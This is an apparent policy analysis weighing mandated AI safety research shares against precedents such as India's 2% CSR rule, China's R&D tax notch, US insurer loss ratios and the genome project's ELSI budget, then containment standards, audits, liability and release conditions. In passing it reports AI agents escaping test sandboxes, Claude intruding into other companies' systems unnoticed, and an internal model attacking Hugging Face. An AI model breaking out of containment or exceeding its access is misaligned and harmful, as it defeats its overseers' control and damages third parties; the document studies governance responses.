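| India: 2% of profits on social causes | Yes | Mostly, though some may have replaced advertising | Not measured | Partly, as large firms above 2% cut back |
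| China: lower tax for firms that spend 3 to 6% of sales on research | Yes | Partly, as firms relabelled about 24% of reported research | The real research seems to have raised productivity | Many firms stopped just above the line |
| United States: 80 to 85% of premiums on care | Yes | Mostly | Unclear | Apparently not |
| Human Genome Project: 3%, later 5%, on ethical and social research | Yes | Yes | Mixed | Nearly, as the share has stayed just above 5% |

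### India's 2 percent rule

Since the 2015 financial year, Indian law has required larger companies to spend at least 2 percent of their average profit over the previous three years on causes such as schools, health care and the environment. The requirement applies to any company with a net worth above 5 billion rupees, sales above 10 billion or a profit above 50 million (roughly $770,000). Spending in the normal course of business does not count. A company that falls short can avoid a penalty by explaining why, although *The Political Economy of India's Corporate Social Responsibility Reforms* notes that penalties have increased over time.

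*The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) compared firms that the law covered with firms that it did not. The share of firms reporting any spending on social responsibility rose by about 33 percentage points more among the covered firms. Few firms had to publish these figures before the law, so some of the increase may be due to better reporting.

The figures are more reliable for the largest firms, which already had to disclose their spending. Dharmapala and Khanna found complete figures for 55 of them:

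| Large firms | Share of profit, year before | Share of profit, first year | Total, year before | Total, first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 firms that started below 2% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 14.1 billion rupees | 22.6 billion rupees |
| 10 firms that started at 2% or more | 2.7% | 2.2% | 16.4 billion rupees | 13.0 billion rupees |

Total spending rose by about 17 percent, but cuts by the 10 more generous firms offset 40 percent of what the other 45 added. Further tests suggest these firms were not just returning to normal after an unusually generous year. Still, the sample is tiny, and there was no comparison group because the law covered every large firm.

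ISB's *How a mandate shrunk India Inc's voluntary philanthropy* suggests that generous firms cut back because, once everyone has to give, giving no longer makes a company stand out to customers and investors. Firms may also have run out of worthwhile projects, or found the paperwork for anything above 2 percent too expensive. One executive quoted in Columbia Business School's *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* said that charitable giving had once built the company's reputation, but "now it's just about legal compliance."

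Some of the new spending on social projects may also have come out of advertising budgets, since covered firms became less likely to advertise. Investors do not seem to have expected much in return for the money. When the government announced the rule in 2010, at first as a strict requirement, firms just above the profit threshold lost about 3 percent of their market value relative to firms just below it.

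Like Suleyman and Bhaskar's proposal, the Indian rule requires large companies to put a fixed percentage toward work that mostly benefits other people. The ceiling effect seems less worrying for a 20 percent safety share, at least at first. A company that devotes 6 percent of its research computing to safety, as Anthropic is estimated to do, would have to add safety research to comply. A low starting minimum, such as the 5 percent of all computing power that AI Futures Project would begin with, would be riskier. Some companies may already be close to that level, which would be enough under the law.

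### China's tax cut for research

China's InnoCom programme lets a high-tech firm pay corporate tax at 15 percent if its research spending reaches a set share of its sales. Until 2008, the normal rate for Chinese-owned firms was 33 percent and the required share was 5 percent. A reform then lowered the normal rate to 25 percent and set the required share at 6 percent for small firms, 4 percent for medium-sized ones and 3 percent for large ones.

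The tax cut applies to all of a firm's profit, so a small increase in research spending can save a lot of tax. Suppose a large firm has sales of 300 million yuan, a taxable profit of 30 million and research spending of 2.5 percent of sales. Spending another 1.5 million yuan on research would bring it to 3 percent and save it about 3 million in tax. The firm gains about 1.5 million even if the research is worthless. It gains about 3 million if it can instead describe 1.5 million of existing office costs as research.

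*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) found from tax returns that many firms reported research spending just above the level that qualified them for a tax cut. In 2011, the tax cut raised reported research spending by 25 percent among large firms, 17 percent among medium-sized ones and 10 percent among small ones.

Chinese firms list research as an administrative expense in their accounts. Chen and colleagues found that other administrative expenses dropped sharply at exactly the level of reported research that qualified firms for the tax cut, which is hard to explain unless firms were moving costs from one category to the other. They used a model of firms' choices to estimate that 24.2 percent of reported research was relabelled. The rest was real and apparently useful, since the model implies that doubling a firm's real research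 would raise its productivity by 9 percent.

If AI companies relabelled the same fraction, a company that reported spending 20 percent on safety research would actually spend about 15 percent. That would still be a large increase for a company that now spends 6 percent.

The fraction could easily be higher in AI, though. A tax inspector can usually tell research spending from other office expenses, but even experts disagree about whether training a model to follow instructions is safety research. Chinese firms were also applying for a reward, and could pay the normal tax rate if they found the rules too troublesome, whereas an AI company under a quota would be trying to avoid a penalty.

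### American health insurers

Since 2011, American health insurers have had to spend at least 80 percent of their premiums, or 85 percent for large-employer plans, on medical care and improving its quality. If an insurer collects $100 in premiums for individual policies and spends only $79 on care, it must return $1 to its customers. The rule was supposed to make insurance cheaper.

*Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2018) found that insurers that had been below the required minimum complied mainly by paying out more in medical claims, while premiums stayed about the same. Claims rose by 7 percent for individual policies and by 2 percent for group policies, although the second estimate is imprecise. Administrative costs changed too little for relabelling to explain the increase. Insurers that were already above the minimum barely changed, so the ceiling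 effect seen in India is not inevitable.

Cicala and colleagues attribute the higher claims to the fact that an insurer already below 80 percent has little reason to cut costs further. It has to pay staff to check bills and bargain with hospitals, but must hand any further savings to its customers. Marone told the American Economic Association that the extra spending had probably reduced what some patients paid out of pocket, so it was not necessarily wasted.

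A safety quota could discourage efficiency in the same way. Suppose a company must use 20 of its 100 units of research computing for safety, and its safety team finds a way to run the same experiments with 15. Switching to the new method would leave the company 5 units short of the quota. It might make up the difference with more safety research, which would be the best outcome, but it could also keep running the experiments at their old size.

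The insurance rule also shows how a company can count payments to itself toward a quota. UnitedHealthcare, the largest American health insurer, has the same owner as Optum, which runs a large network of doctors. Brown University School of Public Health's *UnitedHealthcare pays more to its own physician practices than others, study finds* (2025) describes research showing that the insurer paid Optum practices about 17 percent more than other practices in the same region, and up to 61 percent more where it had a large share of the market. The higher payments count as spending on care, but the money stays in the same corporate group. The study does not accuse the company of breaking the law, and UnitedHealth strongly disputes its findings.

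An AI company that belongs to a larger group could similarly pay a sister company a high price for the chips its safety team uses. Measuring the share in computing power instead of money would prevent this trick, because paying more for the same chips does not add computing power.

The penalties seem to have mattered a great deal. Before the national rule, 29 states had minimums, but these were often low and rarely enforced. Even in states that set the minimum for individual policies at 75 percent or more, over 40 percent of the coverage in 2010 was in plans that fell short. Under the national rule, missing the target automatically costs the insurer money. Private plans in Medicare, the public programme for older Americans, face harsher penalties. According to the Center for American Progress, a plan that misses its 85 percent target for three consecutive years cannot accept new members,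 and after five years the government can end its contract. Eight plans have lost the right to enrol new members under this rule since 2020.

### The Human Genome Project's 5 percent

In 1988, James Watson, who led the genome project at the US National Institutes of Health, announced that part of the project's budget would pay for research on its effects on society. The share was 3 percent at first and reached 5 percent in 1991. In 1993, Congress required by law that it be "not less than 5 percent".

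The programme still exists. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that it received between 5.1 and 5.4 percent of the genome institute's outside research budget each year from 2018 to 2021. The legal minimum has effectively set that share. The programme's funding has grown because the institute's budget has. Funding rose from $1.57 million in 1990 to $23.53 million in 2023, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024).

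The programme paid for work that probably would not have existed otherwise. Dolan and colleagues write that almost no literature existed on the social effects of a new technology before the programme began. They credit this research with contributing to a 2008 law against genetic discrimination and to the evidence behind a Supreme Court decision against patents on human genes.

The programme's independence was more doubtful. Lori Andrews, a lawyer who chaired its working group, recalled Watson saying he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". In 1996, Watson's successor, Francis Collins, vetoed the group's plan for a book on genetics and behaviour. Andrews resigned, complaining of interference with the group's budget and opinions. Collins denied silencing the group but said its autonomy needed some limits.

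An outside review, NHGRI's *ELSI Assessment Panel (EAP) Report* (2008), found that the institute had set up the programme without any "crisp, operational and compelling definition of its task". It also criticised the management and said the programme had no effective advisers. But the reviewers thought the programme had produced a lot of good scholarship, some of which had directly informed policy.

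This case is the closest of the four to a safety share in purpose, because a research programme was paying to study its own dangers. Its circumstances were much easier, since a public agency with no shareholders gave out the money through open competition. An AI company would choose its own safety projects, and some of the results could delay its products. If a public agency had trouble leaving its critics alone, a company probably would too.

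### What a better quota might look like

Supporters of a safety share can reply that lawmakers would learn from these cases. The most obvious remedy is auditing. Chen and colleagues argue that when relabelling is common, China's fixed line may work better than an ordinary tax credit, because officials can concentrate on the firms that apply for the lower rate. A safety quota would apply to only a handful of developers, so a regulator could examine each one closely, though this would not settle disputes about definitions.

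If companies had to publish their safety research, outsiders could judge its quality, even if they could not check how many chips it had used. AI Futures Project's plan relies on this. Similarly, researchers found the difference in Optum's payments by using data that a federal transparency rule had made public. Some useful safety work, such as a detailed account of how to escape a particular sandbox, would still have to stay secret.

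A more drastic option is to require companies to pay a levy into an independent fund, which would award grants in open competition. The payments would be easy to verify, and companies could not veto the results. Similar ideas came up for the genome project. In 1992 a House committee proposed that some of the grant money from the project's ethics programme should support an outside advisory commission. The philosopher Philip Kitcher later objected that the programme's place inside the project prevented truly independent criticism. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument*, which describes Kitcher's objection, proposes that research on deliberately altering the climate should set aside 5 percent for independent work.

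The drawback for AI is that an outside researcher with a grant cannot study an unreleased model unless the developer allows it, and much of the most urgent work concerns unreleased models. A law could therefore divide the required share. For example, it could let a company spend three quarters in-house and require it to give the rest to the fund, along with access to its models. Any exact split would be a guess, but even a modest outside fund would give critics an income that the company did not control.

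Any large quota must also allow for a shortage of good projects. Under the genome law, *42 USC 285s*, the 5 percent minimum does not apply in a year when the institute's director certifies to Congress that too few proposals meet the required standard. An AI law could include a similar exception, but someone other than the company should decide when it applies, because a company that wanted to spend less on safety could reject every proposal.

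### Whether any AI law sets a safety share

No AI law or bill appears to set a minimum share for safety research. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six US state bills (some now law) with three other sets of rules, as they stood in June 2026. All nine call for developers to write a safety plan, publish at least part of it, assess the risks of their models and take steps to reduce them. None of these common duties includes a spending level. SB 27, the California bill introduced in December, sets a percentage, but it is a cap on frontier research.

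California's existing law, SB 53, follows the common pattern, which *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. The approach is meant to produce evidence for later rules, which makes sense when nobody is sure what those rules should be.

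*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, argues that no current law or proposal requires a company's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. It adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years.

A quota would not close that gap, because it would not require any particular safeguard. The main alternative is to require results and let the company decide how much to spend on achieving them. This avoids the argument about what counts as safety research. But a regulator can require only what somebody knows how to do and check, so rules on results are better suited to containment than to alignment.

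### Containment standards

A containment standard could require a developer to confirm before each dangerous test that the sandbox has no route to the internet, and to name someone who must stop the test if nobody can explain an alarm. An inspector can check both requirements. The first alone would probably have prevented most of the 2026 cases in which somebody had left a connection open.

Companies now write such standards for themselves. Six companies signed an accord at the White House in September that had no deadlines, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that they agreed to some in December. By December 31, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each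 is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

These are useful promises with dates that anyone can check, but they are voluntary, and a company can set its own minimum low.

State laws do little to fill this gap. Nearly all the rules CSIS compared include security measures, but these are mostly meant to keep intruders away from a model and its weights, and are much less specific about containing the model's own actions. A vetoed California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. That was one of its most controversial provisions, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes it.

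A detailed standard can also become outdated. OpenAI's repaired package service might have passed an inspection for known flaws, yet agents soon got past it. A better rule might require the containment to withstand two weeks of breakout attempts by an outside team using the developer's most capable model. A pass would still show only that this team had failed in two weeks. Companies might also treat the standard as all they had to do, much as the Indian firms that had been giving more than 2 percent moved down towards it.

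### Outside audits

Lawmakers have repeatedly proposed compulsory outside checks on AI models and then dropped them. According to CSIS, earlier versions of both the California and New York laws required them, but the final versions only require developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois requires outside evaluation, and a Michigan bill would too, but the text of the EU's AI Act does not.

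The companies' December agreement goes further than most of these laws by promising an auditor at all six firms. But Stan points out that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor hired on December 31 could still be negotiating access to the company's records a year later without anyone breaking the agreement.

There may also be too few qualified auditors. ARI thinks an independent private market for this work does not yet exist, so the government should do the checking at first and approve any private firms that take over later. Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) supported two California bills meant to build such a market. SB 813 would create a process for designating qualified assessors, and AB 1405 would set rules on auditors' registration and independence. OpenAI also called for compulsory national safety rules, which would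 bind the company itself, though it also has an interest in influencing what they say.

Government checking also has a problem with independence. The US centre that tests advanced models is part of the Commerce Department. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials have also been asked to report informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about political influence. An auditor paid by the company has a reason to be lenient, and so may an office close to politicians who want fast AI development. Using both would be safer than relying on either, especially if both had to publish their conclusions.

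### Liability

Liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes, directly addresses the main economic argument for a quota, that developers bear too little of that harm. In the earlier example, a developer had no financial reason to spend $1 billion on research that would prevent $3 billion of harm. If courts made the developer pay for more than a third of that harm, the research would save it more than it cost, and no one would have to decide whether the work counted as safety research.

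This works only if victims find out, and neither company that Anthropic reached had noticed Claude's intrusion. If only one victim in four discovers the harm and wins full compensation, the developer bears about a quarter of the cost and the research is again a bad investment. OpenAI has proposed a rule that would partly remedy this by requiring developers to notify an organisation promptly in writing if a model bypasses the organisation's security without permission and then reads, changes or destroys protected material.

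California is testing liability in court. The Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026 that the state had sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A win for California would give every developer a financial reason to improve its containment, but lawsuits are slow and start only after the damage. Liability would also add little incentive to prevent a disaster that cost more than the company was worth.

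### Conditions on release

A government can also forbid companies from releasing a model until it passes certain tests. This could lead companies to fund safety research, because a company that cannot sell its model has a strong reason to find out why it failed. The company would also have a reason to train the model to do well on those particular tests, so the examiners would need to keep some of them secret.

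The United States has come close to this without passing a law. The Trump administration's June order set up a voluntary system for giving the government early access to models. The same month, the administration restricted Anthropic's most capable models through export controls and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI calls the result a licensing scheme in all but name, and wants a clear procedure with published standards instead. That seems right even if both decisions were justified, because companies can't prepare for a test without knowing what it covers.

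The EU has stronger powers. Its AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than any US state law, according to CSIS. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps before the end of the month.

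The Act may not apply to what those companies did, because it exempts research. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests from which the agents escaped. If they are right, the Commission could keep a dangerous model off the European market but could not use the Act to punish a developer for letting the same model escape during a test. A rule that applied only at release would not have stopped the internal research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.
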